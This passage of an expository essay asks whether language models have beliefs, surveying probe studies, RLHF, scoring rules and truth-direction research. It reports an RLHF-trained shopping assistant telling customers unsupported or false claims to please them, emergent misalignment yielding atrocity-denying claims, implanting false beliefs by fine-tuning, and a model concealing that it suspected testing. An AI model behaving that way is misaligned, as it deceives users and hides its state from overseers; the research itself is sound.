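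Both kinds of network learned about the same city by predicting the next turn. A poor map was good enough for predicting shortest routes, which is the possibility described in premise 4. Random routes pass through the same places in many different ways, and predicting them probably requires keeping track of the taxi's location. In the network that learned from random routes, training seems to have selected the location signal for its accuracy. Hofweber and colleagues' argument therefore looks right about some pretrained networks and wrong about others with the same objective.

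The network can also, in a sense, correct its location signal. When the wrong intersection took over, it usually had the same legal turns as the true one, so the next turn was still legal. The network could then recover the right location from its record of where the taxi had been. This makes the signal more like a belief than the frog's response to pellets is. The network can also use the map for any destination, because a separate signal encodes the direction of the goal. When Beckmann and colleagues removed that signal, the network still made legal turns but was much worse at reaching distant destinations. However, the network can check only the sequence of turns it has received, so it has no way to find out that a street has closed.

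A study of planetary orbits was less encouraging. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the positions of planets. They then repeatedly fitted it to small artificial datasets that obeyed Newton's laws and checked whether it extrapolated as those laws require. The network predicted orbits very accurately, but nothing in it corresponded to the force of gravity.

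In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. The earlier study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, and the network had to learn from scratch which of them were neighbours. After training on 20 billion tokens, it had learned this only roughly, and a circular orbit appeared in its internal activity as a blurred cloud. Without accurate distances, it could hardly have worked out a force that depends on distance.

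Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks coordinates as continuous numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. What the networks learned depended on how much of the past they could use. A network given a long stretch of an orbit fitted an ellipse to it, the shape the astronomer Johannes Kepler used to describe orbits, and continued the curve. A network given only the most recent positions learned to represent the force on the planet, as in Newton's theory. Both kinds of network were trained to predict the next position, so the objective did not determine which representation they learned. The ellipse is a true description of the orbit, but it leaves out why the planet moves as it does.

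All these experiments are a poor guide to ordinary language because their training data contained nothing untrue. Every sequence was a legal game, a possible route or a computed orbit. Human writing includes lies, jokes and novels, and a model can often predict it by representing what people say without representing whether they are right.

### Text chosen because it is true

One possible remedy is to train a model only on true text. Hofweber and colleagues think this could make truth the standard for the model's internal states, but only if somebody chose the text because it was true. If the text merely happened to be true, its truth would have no bearing on what the states are for, just as a stone that happens to keep a door open was not made for that purpose.

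This distinction has the odd consequence that two models could be identical, and identically trained, yet differ in whether they have beliefs. Suppose two developers train identical models on the same file of true sentences, but one chose the file because it was true and the other because it was cheap. On this view, only the first developer's model may have beliefs. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a similar result for two models that arrive at identical parameters by different kinds of training. The case of the two developers is harder to accept because their training was also identical.

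The two files still have different histories. The first developer would have removed any sentence they found to be false, so the truth of the sentences helps explain why they are in the file. Indirectly, it also helps explain why the model has the states that predict them. It is unclear whether this indirect explanation is enough to give those states a function. Hofweber and colleagues say that more work is needed on what makes truth the standard for a state.

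True text also does not guarantee true representations. The sunrise times in the earlier example were all correct, but a model could still predict them by representing the sun as circling the earth. The taxi networks provide evidence of this, since the one trained on shortest routes had a poor map even though every route in its data was a real route through Manhattan. To favour accurate representations, a curator would need text that is both true and varied enough that inaccurate representations predict it badly.

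In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would learn from what people write without assuming it is true. One part of the system would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would treat the fact that somebody wrote a sentence as an observation to explain, and would assess separately whether the sentence was true. If 40% of writers named Sydney as Australia's capital, the system should conclude that the capital is Canberra and that many people get it wrong.

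A system that started out favouring simple theories would go on favouring a simple but false one until it met data that a rival theory predicted differently. In Bayesian reasoning, the odds between two theories after seeing the data equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities that the theories gave to the data. If both predicted the data equally well, that ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. Human scientists face the same difficulty, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. Scientist AI would differ from an ordinary pretrained model because its designers want its probabilities to concern what is true. If it confidently named Sydney as the capital of Australia, it would have failed at its task, even if most writers agreed with it.

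## A chat model rewarded for answers people rate as true

A pretrained model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. To turn it into a chatbot, developers train it further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The standard form of RLHF has three steps.

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same question. People working as raters choose the answer they prefer, following the developer's guidelines.
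2. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, and a gap of d between two scores means a probability of 1/(1 + e^−d) that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring answer. For a gap of 2 points, this is about 88%.
3. The chat model answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and training adjusts the chat model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model's probabilities helps to keep the answers fluent.

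A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the chat model directly on the raters' choices. Both methods depend on people's judgements of pieces of text.

### Truth as a new standard

Raters can favour an answer because it is true, as well as because it is concise or elegant. Hofweber and colleagues think training on ratings for truth could give a chat model beliefs that a pretrained model lacks. If the training rewards truthful answers, the model's internal states have a purpose besides predicting text, and false states fail to serve it. They add that these states ought to be consistent with one another, because contradictory states cannot all be true.

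Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a related conclusion from their two conditions for representing the world. When raters reward factual accuracy, training keeps the internal states that help produce accurate answers. An answer's accuracy depends on the world, so these states acquire the function of carrying information about the world. At least on subjects where the raters cared about accuracy, the model, like the frog, can have states with this function even if it is often wrong.

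They think that rewards for helpfulness or harmlessness also depend on the world, since whether advice helps someone depends on more than words. That may be enough to explain how a model's states can be about anything, which is their purpose, but belief requires more, because a false answer can also be helpful. Of the usual goals of RLHF, only honesty or accuracy could make truth the standard.

The philosopher Grindrod objects that RLHF is too minor a procedure to determine whether a model's states are about the world, since pretraining gives language models most of their abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and meaning are separate, because some simple organisms have states that are about the world and some impressive systems may not.

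A harder version of the objection is that pretraining also built most of the states a chat model uses, and RLHF merely left them in place. But selection can give an old structure a new function. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of them flew, and a bird's wing feathers are now for flying because selection has since kept them for that. A state left over from pretraining could likewise acquire the function of being accurate if its accuracy explains why it survived RLHF. This is plausible for states that affect many of the answers people rated, but less so for a state that represents an obscure river nobody asked about during RLHF.

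### When the raters are wrong

A rater who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia will reward the answer "Sydney". Hofweber and colleagues raise this problem, noting that the reward follows what the raters believe rather than what is true. They compare it with an old problem about perception, which is that perception arguably shows us only how things appear. They leave both problems open, but few people conclude from the problem about perception that humans have no beliefs.

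The comparison with animals is only partly reassuring, because training doesn't penalize a chat model for a mistake that its raters share. An animal that misjudges the edge of a cliff falls off, whatever other animals think.

How much this matters depends on the kind of mistakes raters make. Suppose they misjudge one answer in ten. If their mistakes are random, the model cannot predict them, so it does best by always giving the true answer, which wins approval 90% of the time. If the mistakes instead all concern a few popular misconceptions, a model that represents what raters think about those subjects can win approval every time. Real raters presumably make both kinds of mistake, so the same training could select some internal states for their accuracy and others for matching what people think.

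One reply is that the developer wanted true answers and would have corrected a rater who rewarded "Sydney". On Hofweber and colleagues' view, the standard for a model's states depends on what the training was for, so the state behind "Sydney" is defective even though it earned a reward. But the developer's purpose alone is too weak a test for whether a truth standard applies, because a developer could sincerely want truth and then run training that rewards only flattery.

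The developer's wish seems to matter only as far as it affects which answers earn rewards. If the developer hires experts, gives raters reference works, or throws out ratings that prove mistaken, then the truth of an answer helps explain why it earned a high rating. This is the best reply to the objection about raters, and it makes having a truth standard a matter of degree. The case for such a standard is stronger for a model whose raters checked the facts than for one whose raters went by first impressions.

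### A borrowed connection with the world

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues against Coelho Mollo and Millière that RLHF would not connect a model with the world even if the raters knew all the facts. A frog that snaps at nothing goes hungry, so the world its states are supposed to represent also selects those states. A language model's training instead selects text that satisfies the raters. The raters have lived in the world and apply standards of fact, but the model receives only a number that makes similar text more or less likely. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection with the world derives entirely from the raters.

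Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. Their language changes to suit their new life, and "outside" comes to mean a lethal vacuum. The model keeps recommending a step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on the settlers' writing. Cojocariu concludes that the model's states vary with text about a world, not with the world itself.

This objection combines two complaints. The first, that somebody else sets the model's standard, does not seem to matter on its own. A sniffer dog gets a treat when its handler judges that it has found drugs, and we still credit the dog, not the handler, with recognizing the smell.

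The second complaint is that the model, unlike the dog, has no contact of its own with what it represents. People also think about things such as enriched uranium without any contact of their own, but Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that depending on others for everything is a substantial difference from animals. The Mars example confirms that the model depends on others, but it doesn't show that its states lack a standard. A settler who slept through the journey might also wake up thinking it was safe to go outside, and this would be a false belief. The model would simply be wrong, with no way to find out, until someone told it where it was. It could then use what it had learned about Mars and advise against going out.

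Cojocariu would not accept this reply, because Cojocariu holds that words connect with the world only through a living creature's own experience of it. If this is right, no reward could connect a chat model's words with the world, however well the reward matched the facts. But the obstacle would then be the model's lack of experience, and whether belief requires experience is a separate question from whether it aims at truth.

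### Agent or database

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) asks whether chat models are the kind of thing that could aim at truth, and contrasts agents with databases. A database does not itself aim to contain only true or consistent records. If two of its entries contradict each other, the people who maintain it are at fault. Hase and colleagues think RLHF moves models some way towards being "truth-seeking agents", by which they mean agents that aim to keep their beliefs true and consistent, not ones that go out and gather evidence. But nobody knows how far, and a chat model may still be largely a store of its pretraining data.

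New information should help to tell the two apart. Someone who learns that a stranger studied at a school of architecture will think it more likely that the stranger is an architect, whereas entering the school in a database leaves the entry for occupation unchanged. To test for such connections, Hase and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on artificial sentences about people and places, then changed one fact by training it a little more. They compared the model's probabilities for related facts with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner given the same information. The model's probabilities for those facts did not change as they should have, so in this respect it resembled a database.

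This model had not been trained with RLHF, however. Changing a model's parameters is also more like operating on someone's memory than telling them something, and a person might fail to draw the right conclusions from a memory a surgeon implanted. Hase and colleagues doubt that RLHF would help, because it rewards answers against a fixed set of labels and so never requires the model to keep up with a changing world.

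They also mention contrary findings. Users can talk chatbots into some false claims but not others, and during further training models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved informative. A database does neither. So evidence seems able to change what a chat model treats as true within a conversation, even if editing its parameters does not produce an orderly change of mind. On the account of belief used here, a state must be open to correction to count as a belief, and the conversation provides this.

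### What the rewards have done to the answers

Rewards from people do not always favour truth. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured what can happen when rewards favour something else. They use "bullshit" as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt did, to mean speech produced without regard for whether it is true.

In one of their experiments, a chat model acted as a shopping assistant for a customer who wanted a product with a certain feature but could see only the prices. The assistant had information showing that the cheapest product had the feature, showing that it didn't, or leaving it unclear. The researchers compared models before and after RLHF that rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction. This table gives the share of cases in which Llama-3-8b told the customer that the cheapest product had the feature.

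| What the assistant's information showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Customers also became more satisfied, partly because the assistant was telling them what they hoped to hear. After RLHF, more than 80% of its answers got the top rating.

Liang and colleagues then asked whether the model had lost track of the facts or had stopped reporting them. They asked it about the same facts in multiple-choice form and treated the probability it gave to an answer as its internal belief. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between this probability and what the model tells the customer. The index is near 1 if the model's claims are unrelated to its belief, and near 0 if they follow the belief or systematically contradict it,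 since a liar also has to pay attention to the truth. RLHF raised the index by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it.

The answer to a multiple-choice question is an output, so the experiment does not directly show what is inside the model. It does suggest that the model retained information about the product even when its sales claims did not reflect it. If so, the experiment is stronger evidence that the model's claims were dishonest than that it lacked beliefs. A human salesman who says whatever sells still believes that the phone lacks the feature. But the reward is unlikely to make truth the standard for the model's internal state, because "yes, it has that" pleased customers whether or not it was true. If truth is the standard for that state, something else must make it so, perhaps pretraining.

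This experiment rewarded satisfaction, not accuracy, so it does not test the proposal from Hofweber's group, which was to reward truthfulness. It better supports the point that training a model with human feedback does not necessarily train it to be truthful. The models were also small ones from 2023 and 2024, and the effects were much smaller on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, where four kinds of misleading language each became 8 to 10 percentage points more common.

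Rewarding only correct answers causes a different problem, because it encourages models to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They trace such errors partly to pretraining. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

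Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave credit only for correct answers, so "I don't know" scored no better than a mistake. On such a test, a model with any chance of being right will score higher on average if it guesses.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests state a confidence threshold, t, and give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −t/(1 − t) for a mistake. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points. A model with a probability p of being right then expects p − 9(1 − p) points from answering, which is more than zero only if p is above 0.9. Below that, it scores better on average by saying it doesn't know.

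Someone who guesses on a test can still have beliefs that aim at truth. Students who guess want to pick the most likely answer, so they need to be right about which answer that is. A reward for correct answers therefore favours accurate internal states, which the shop assistant's reward did not. But it does not favour matching how sure the model sounds to how sure it should be.

### Paying for honest confidence

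In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues (2025) changed the reward to supply that connection. Their models give an answer and then a number, q, between 0 and 1, for their confidence in it. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that 1 or 0. At a confidence of 0.8, a correct answer earns 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 and a wrong one earns 0 − 0.8² = −0.64.

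If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (p − q)².

The last term is zero when q equals p, so the model gets the highest expected reward by stating its actual chance of being right. A penalty with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model still does best by picking the answer most likely to be right.

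*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the penalty here must have an upper limit, as the squared gap does. A logarithmic penalty, −ln of the probability the model gave to what actually happened, is also a proper scoring rule, but it wouldn't work because it can grow without limit. The next table shows the expected rewards when the model's best guess has a 0.3 chance of being right.

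| What the model does | Correctness alone | Minus squared gap | Minus logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives its best guess, confidence 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| Gives its best guess, confidence 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.27 | −1.34 |
| Gives its best guess, confidence 1 | 0.3 | −0.4 | minus infinity |
| Gives an answer it knows is wrong, confidence 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a reward for correctness alone, guessing helps and the stated confidence makes no difference. With the squared-gap penalty, an honest guess is best and claiming certainty is worst. With the logarithmic penalty, the best choice is to give an answer that is sure to be wrong and say so, which earns no reward but avoids any risk of a penalty.

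Damani and colleagues found that ordinary training on correctness made models' stated confidence less reliable, while their own method made it substantially more reliable without much loss of accuracy. These results held for both the kinds of question used in training and unfamiliar ones. Their method also did better than training a separate program to assign confidence scores to finished answers.

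This may not bring the model's internal states closer to aiming at truth, since the reward depends only on what the model writes. A model might learn to write "0.05" after any question about an obscure person's birthday, without representing any birthday more accurately. If the model also succeeds on unfamiliar questions, it is less likely to be using such a crude rule, but it could still be using a subtler one.

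Still, the new reward changes what training can select for inside the model. Under a reward for correctness alone, a model whose best guess has a 0.3 chance of being right loses nothing by treating that chance as 0.9. Under the squared-gap penalty, stating 0.9 instead of 0.3 lowers its expected reward by 0.36. Training can therefore favor an internal state that tracks how likely the answer is to be right, and favor it because it is accurate. If the stated number depends on such a state, the method has given at least one internal state a standard of accuracy, in addition to changing how the model expresses confidence.

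However, this state would be about the model's own chance of success, where "success" means matching the answer that the trainers marked as correct. If they marked Sydney as the capital of Australia, the model does best by answering "Sydney" with high confidence. Mistaken answer keys therefore cause the same problem as mistaken raters. The problem is least serious in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the result, and most serious on questions where people have to decide what counts as right.

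Hase and colleagues point out that a model can express 80% confidence in an answer either by giving the answer a probability of 0.8 or by always writing the answer followed by "I am 80% sure". They note that RLHF has made the probabilities less reliable on some tests, and that nobody knows which of the two better reflects what a model takes to be true. Damani and colleagues directly rewarded the written number, not the probabilities. If the probabilities also became more reliable, that would be some evidence that the training changed more than the confidence the model states.

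## A truth signal read from inside a language model

A chatbot's stated confidence and the probabilities it gives to possible answers are both outputs, and either could differ from what the model takes to be true. Researchers have therefore looked inside models for a signal that marks statements as true or false. Most use a probe, like the one that recovered the Othello board.

To train a truth probe, a researcher collects statements whose truth or falsity nobody disputes, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country", and labels each one true or false. The researcher runs each statement through the language model and records the model's internal activity at one layer at the last word, when the model has processed the whole statement. This activity is a list of thousands of numbers. The probe learns to predict the label from these numbers, without being given the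 statement itself.

The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the list h by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and converts the total to a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Suppose h had only two numbers, and training settled on weights of 3 and 0 and a constant of −3. A statement that produced the activity (2, 5) would get a total of 3, which corresponds to a 0.95 probability of being true, while one that produced (0, 5) would get a probability of 0.05. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activity, and researchers call it a truth direction if statements further along it are more likely to be true. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Bürger and colleagues in which the middle layers of a small model, Llama-3-8B, predicted truth best. The information is therefore present many steps before the model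 chooses its next word.

A successful probe shows that the model's activity carries information about which test statements are true, but not that the model uses this information. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and reversing his predictions. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's opinions, but the uncle does not believe them and still buys shares based on his own mistaken predictions.

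Probes trained on a language model's internal representations are often more accurate than the model's own answers. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) note in *Cognitive Dissonance* that this led some researchers to conclude that models "lie", and ask whether the disagreement could have other causes. One possible cause is that a probe is trained to predict the labels correctly, so it may combine pieces of information that the model never combines when it answers.

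### Four requirements for a belief-like state

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements, besides a successful probe, for a signal to count as belief-like. A signal can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

- *Accuracy*: the signal is mostly right about things the model should know from its training.
- *Coherence*: a statement and its negation get opposite marks, and a rephrased statement gets the same mark as the original. The signal also covers combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
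- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading the signal works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- *Use*: the model relies on the signal, as it would on a belief, to work out what to write.

The reversed forecasts are accurate, so they meet the first requirement, but they fail the last because the uncle doesn't act on them. A signal can also be coherent without being accurate. If a model had a signal for what is true in a carefully plotted novel, the signal would always give a statement and its negation opposite marks, but many of the marks would be wrong about the real world.

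Researchers can test whether a model uses the signal by editing it, as they did with the Othello board. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model advises someone going out in the rain on whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. It recommends the umbrella. A researcher then pushes the activity for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false end of the truth direction. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the signal in its advice.

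People can have reasonable beliefs that are false, and Herrmann and Levinstein admit that a model trained on misleading text could be reasonable and mostly wrong. They still prefer accuracy as a standard, partly because it is easier to test and partly because true beliefs would explain why a model succeeds at its tasks. They also appeal to Donald Davidson, who argued that we cannot make sense of a speaker's beliefs unless we start by assuming that most of them are true. Someone learning an unknown language would start with simple subjects, such as whether it is raining, rather than monetary policy.

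Uniformity is harder to justify as a condition on belief. If a model marked truths about cities in one way and truths about numbers in another, a probe trained on cities would be useless for numbers, but the model does not seem to believe any less as a result. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this requirement is pragmatic, and they expect it to become easier to meet as tools improve.

All four requirements concern what a state does, not what training selected it for. A signal could meet them all and still not be a belief according to Hofweber's group, who think pretraining alone cannot make truth the standard for a model's states. But accuracy and use together are some evidence about selection. If a model does worse when researchers make the signal false, the signal's accuracy was helping it, and training tends to keep what helps. This evidence is weaker when the task is sorting statements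 into true and false, because scrambling a truth signal would obviously hurt performance there, and most of the model's training rewarded it for continuing ordinary text instead.

### From failed probes to better ones

Early truth probes were accurate mainly on the kind of statement they had trained on. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on statements about several subjects and tested them on a subject left out of the training, with impressive results. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and then added the word "not" to some of the statements. Probes that had judged 81% to 83% of scientific statements correctly got only 37% to 41% right when the statements were negated, which is worse than guessing. Even after training that included the original scientific statements and hundreds of negated statements about companies, the probes reached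 only 53% to 60%.

A probe that ignored "not" would have got about 18% of the negated statements right, because it would have been wrong wherever it had been right on the original statements. The probes' actual accuracy fell between this and guessing, so they may have been responding partly to whether the words in a statement belong together, as "earth" belongs with "orbits the sun".

Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid labels by looking for coherence alone. Their probe gives a probability p⁺ to a statement and p⁻ to its negation, and training lowers this loss:

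(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second discourages the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give a loss of only 0.0001, whichever of the two statements is true.

When Levinstein and Herrmann trained such probes on simple statements, the loss was low, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At two of the three layers they examined, the probes gave ordinary statements an average probability of at least 0.97 and negated ones an average below 0.04. They had mostly learned to detect the word "not". A probe like this would coherently but wrongly rate "The earth is flat" as almost certainly true and "The earth is not flat" as almost certainly false.

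Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, had more success with carefully built sets of simple statements. They found that large models represent truth approximately as a single direction. When they moved the activity for a true statement towards the false end of this direction, the model became more likely to call the statement false, and the reverse change made it more likely to call a false statement true. They warned that a probe may find a feature that merely correlates with truth in its training data, so they tested their probes on different datasets. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats this warning for probes that look for deception and sycophancy.

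Their results on uniformity were mixed. The best direction for ordinary statements about cities differed from the best one for negated statements about cities, so Marks and Tegmark considered whether models might represent the truth of each type of statement separately. They also found that linear representations of truth emerged as models got larger, and one of them reports in a comment under the post *how well do truth probes generalise* that probes transferred better between datasets in larger models.

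The signal can also affect a model's behaviour when the signal is wrong. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that models tended to stand by an answer they had just given if their internal signal marked it as correct, and to retract it if the signal marked it as incorrect, even where the signal was mistaken. Steering a model's internal activity towards "correct" or "incorrect" showed that the link was causal. We would expect this of a belief, since people also act on their false beliefs.

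Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four requirements. The evidence was especially good in attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another.

| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Strong in large models |
| Coherence | Moderate across models |
| Uniformity | Truth directions were consistent across subjects when the training data were diverse |
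| Use | Steering along the direction reliably changed behaviour |

This is a large improvement on 2023, when adding "not" was enough to make the probes fail. The results are still weakest on coherence. The uniformity result shows that one direction can work for many subjects, but the model may also have signals specialised for particular subjects. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, on which to have a belief is to have a state that plays the right role.

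### Whose belief the probe reads

A language model learns from text by millions of people who disagree with one another. In 2022 the computer scientist Jacob Andreas proposed that a model predicts such text by inferring, from the opening of a document, what the writer probably believes and wants. On this view a model can represent many people's beliefs without holding any of them itself. A probe might then find only what the current writer would call true.

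Models can keep a character's beliefs apart from the facts of a story. In an example from *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), a model reads that Anna believes the cup is blue although it is really red. A capable model answers "blue" when asked about Anna's belief and "red" when asked about the cup. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) looked for separate signals inside a model that was reading stories. Many attention heads carried information about what an all-knowing observer would believe. Most carried none about what the main character believed, but a probe could read that belief from one group of heads in the middle layers with more than 80% accuracy. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2024) found that such representations were clearly structured in 12 models but easily disturbed by changes to the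 prompt.

These two kinds of signal have different standards of correctness, if they have any. If Anna thinks the red cup is blue, a signal that she believes it is blue would be correct, but a signal that the cup is blue would be incorrect. So a researcher looking for a model's own beliefs needs a signal that stays the same when the speaker changes but the facts do not.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for a truth signal inside language models by having them play people from the past. The 15 personas included ten real people, such as Darwin, and five typical figures of an era. For each persona, they collected 120 false claims that the person would probably have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, and 120 false claims on the same topics that the person would have rejected.

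They gave models a new character in five ways, the last of which did not use the historical personas.

1. *Prompting* told the model who it was, when it lived and what it could know.
2. *Examples in context* showed the model up to 32 questions with answers about the character's life, without naming the character.
3. *Persona fine-tuning* trained the model on 300 answers written in character.
4. *Open Character Training* trained it to prefer answers that fitted a written description of the character's outlook, and then on the character's descriptions of itself.
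5. *Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehaviour that appears after narrow training. Here, training on bad medical advice also made models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

The researchers measured changes in the truth signal on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. They also tested the models' commitment to false claims in two ways. In the first test, they put a false claim into the model's own earlier reply and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the second, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B, the larger of their two main models.

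| Training | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After persona fine-tuning, the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but the truth signal hardly changed. The model usually gave up the character's false beliefs when someone questioned them, often while still speaking as the character. Prompting and examples in context also changed what the model wrote much more than they changed the signal.

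Sturgeon and colleagues found that two kinds of training can both make a model assert falsehoods, but only one of them changes the model's truth signal much. This resembles the difference between believing in the aether and imagining it, as an actor playing Darwin might.

However, their comparison involves different kinds of claims. The figures for persona fine-tuning and Open Character Training concern outdated beliefs of a character's era, whereas the shift of 0.28 concerns claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse those who committed them. Emergent misalignment shifted these claims most and neutral ones hardly at all. The 56% and 82% cover claims of all 13 kinds that the researchers tested in the misaligned model. A shift of 0.28 is only a little more than a quarter of the distance from the average false statement to the average true one, so even the misaligned model did not represent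 these claims exactly as it represents ordinary facts.

Fine-tuning changed the direction that best separated true from false, so the researchers trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model. After emergent misalignment, the cosine between the old and new directions was about 0.58, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The original probe gave equal or larger shifts, so the new probes did not create the result.

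Andreas's view fits part of this evidence, since models do seem able to speak as a particular speaker would. But a model that only simulated speakers, with no view of its own, might be expected to mark the aether as real while playing Darwin, and it mostly did not. Andreas could answer that the stable signal belongs to another simulated speaker, a well-informed modern one that training has made the default. If that speaker's view persists when the model plays others and still determines which claims the model will defend, this may differ little from the model having its own view.

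### Truth or common assertion

Another explanation of these results is that truth probes detect something that usually accompanies truth, such as how plausible a statement is or how often people assert it. Levinstein and Herrmann list several such properties, including being both true and easy to check online, and being either true or asserted in textbooks. These are hard to rule out because researchers need labels they can trust, so they use settled facts, most of which are also widely asserted. Where a label is wrong, a probe may even score higher by tracking common opinion. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's scientific statements included the claim that humans have five senses, which many people say but is not clearly true.

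Under the truth criterion, a signal for truth is defective if it marks a popular misconception as high, while a signal for common assertion that does the same is working correctly.

Ordinary pretraining could favour either. Suppose half of all documents come from careful writers, whose statements are true 95% of the time, and half from careless ones, who are right half the time. After one true statement, the writer's next statement has a 79% chance of being true, but after a false one the chance is only 54%. A model that can distinguish truth from falsehood can therefore better predict what a writer will say next. But if all the careful writers shared a mistake, the most useful signal would mark that mistake as true. In this example, pretraining favours a signal closer to "what careful writers say" than to truth, although the two agree on most subjects.

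Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may be tracking coherence or likelihood, and one of their results could support this. The characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 after persona fine-tuning, which had raised their scores by only 0.05, so they seem to have scored nearly 0.4 before the model took on any character. That is high for falsehoods, possibly because the claims sound plausible or because people once asserted them. However, false claims on the same topics that the characters would have rejected scored nearly as high. The probes may give less decisive scores to claims of this kind than to the plain factual statements they were trained on.

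Other results count against the simplest versions of this explanation. The direction separating what a character would endorse from what it would reject was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction, so the truth probe was not just detecting what the character would say. Emergent misalignment is also hard to explain if the signal records how often people assert things. Training on bad medical advice gives a model no new texts about historical atrocities, yet the signal changed on that subject.

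But a signal that aims at truth should not have moved either, since training rewarded harmful answers about medicine and gave the model no evidence about those atrocities. People's beliefs can also shift without evidence, for example when someone joins a group and adopts its opinions about everything. When told that many experts disagreed, the misaligned model maintained its harmful false claims 56% of the time, compared with 35% for ordinary truths. This single challenge is a weak test of whether evidence could still correct the model, because it gave the model no reasons to change its answer.

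Researchers have also used fine-tuning to implant false beliefs in models. Slocum and colleagues (2025), whose tests Sturgeon and colleagues adapted, measured how deeply models hold these beliefs. They found that implanted facts can behave much like genuine knowledge, but remain brittle when they contradict basic knowledge of the world. False beliefs are still beliefs, so successful implanting does not show that a model's states lack a standard of truth. The brittleness is more informative because it suggests that what a model already represents about the world can count against a new claim, even after training has made the model repeat it.

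Implanting could also help to separate truth from common assertion. Researchers could fine-tune a model on a thousand texts that assert a false claim and a few that give good evidence against it without saying that it is false. The truth signal would mark the claim as true if it followed the number of assertions, but as false if it followed the evidence, even though most of the texts the model had learned to predict asserted the claim.

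Some newer tools do not need labelled statements. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. When they applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes thought it was being tested but did not say so. No list of settled facts could cover such a state, because it concerns the model's present situation. But training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, whether or not they are true, so the researchers checked them by other methods. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, argues that inspecting internal activity is becoming more urgent because models may do more of their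 thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

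## Belief inferred from behaviour alone

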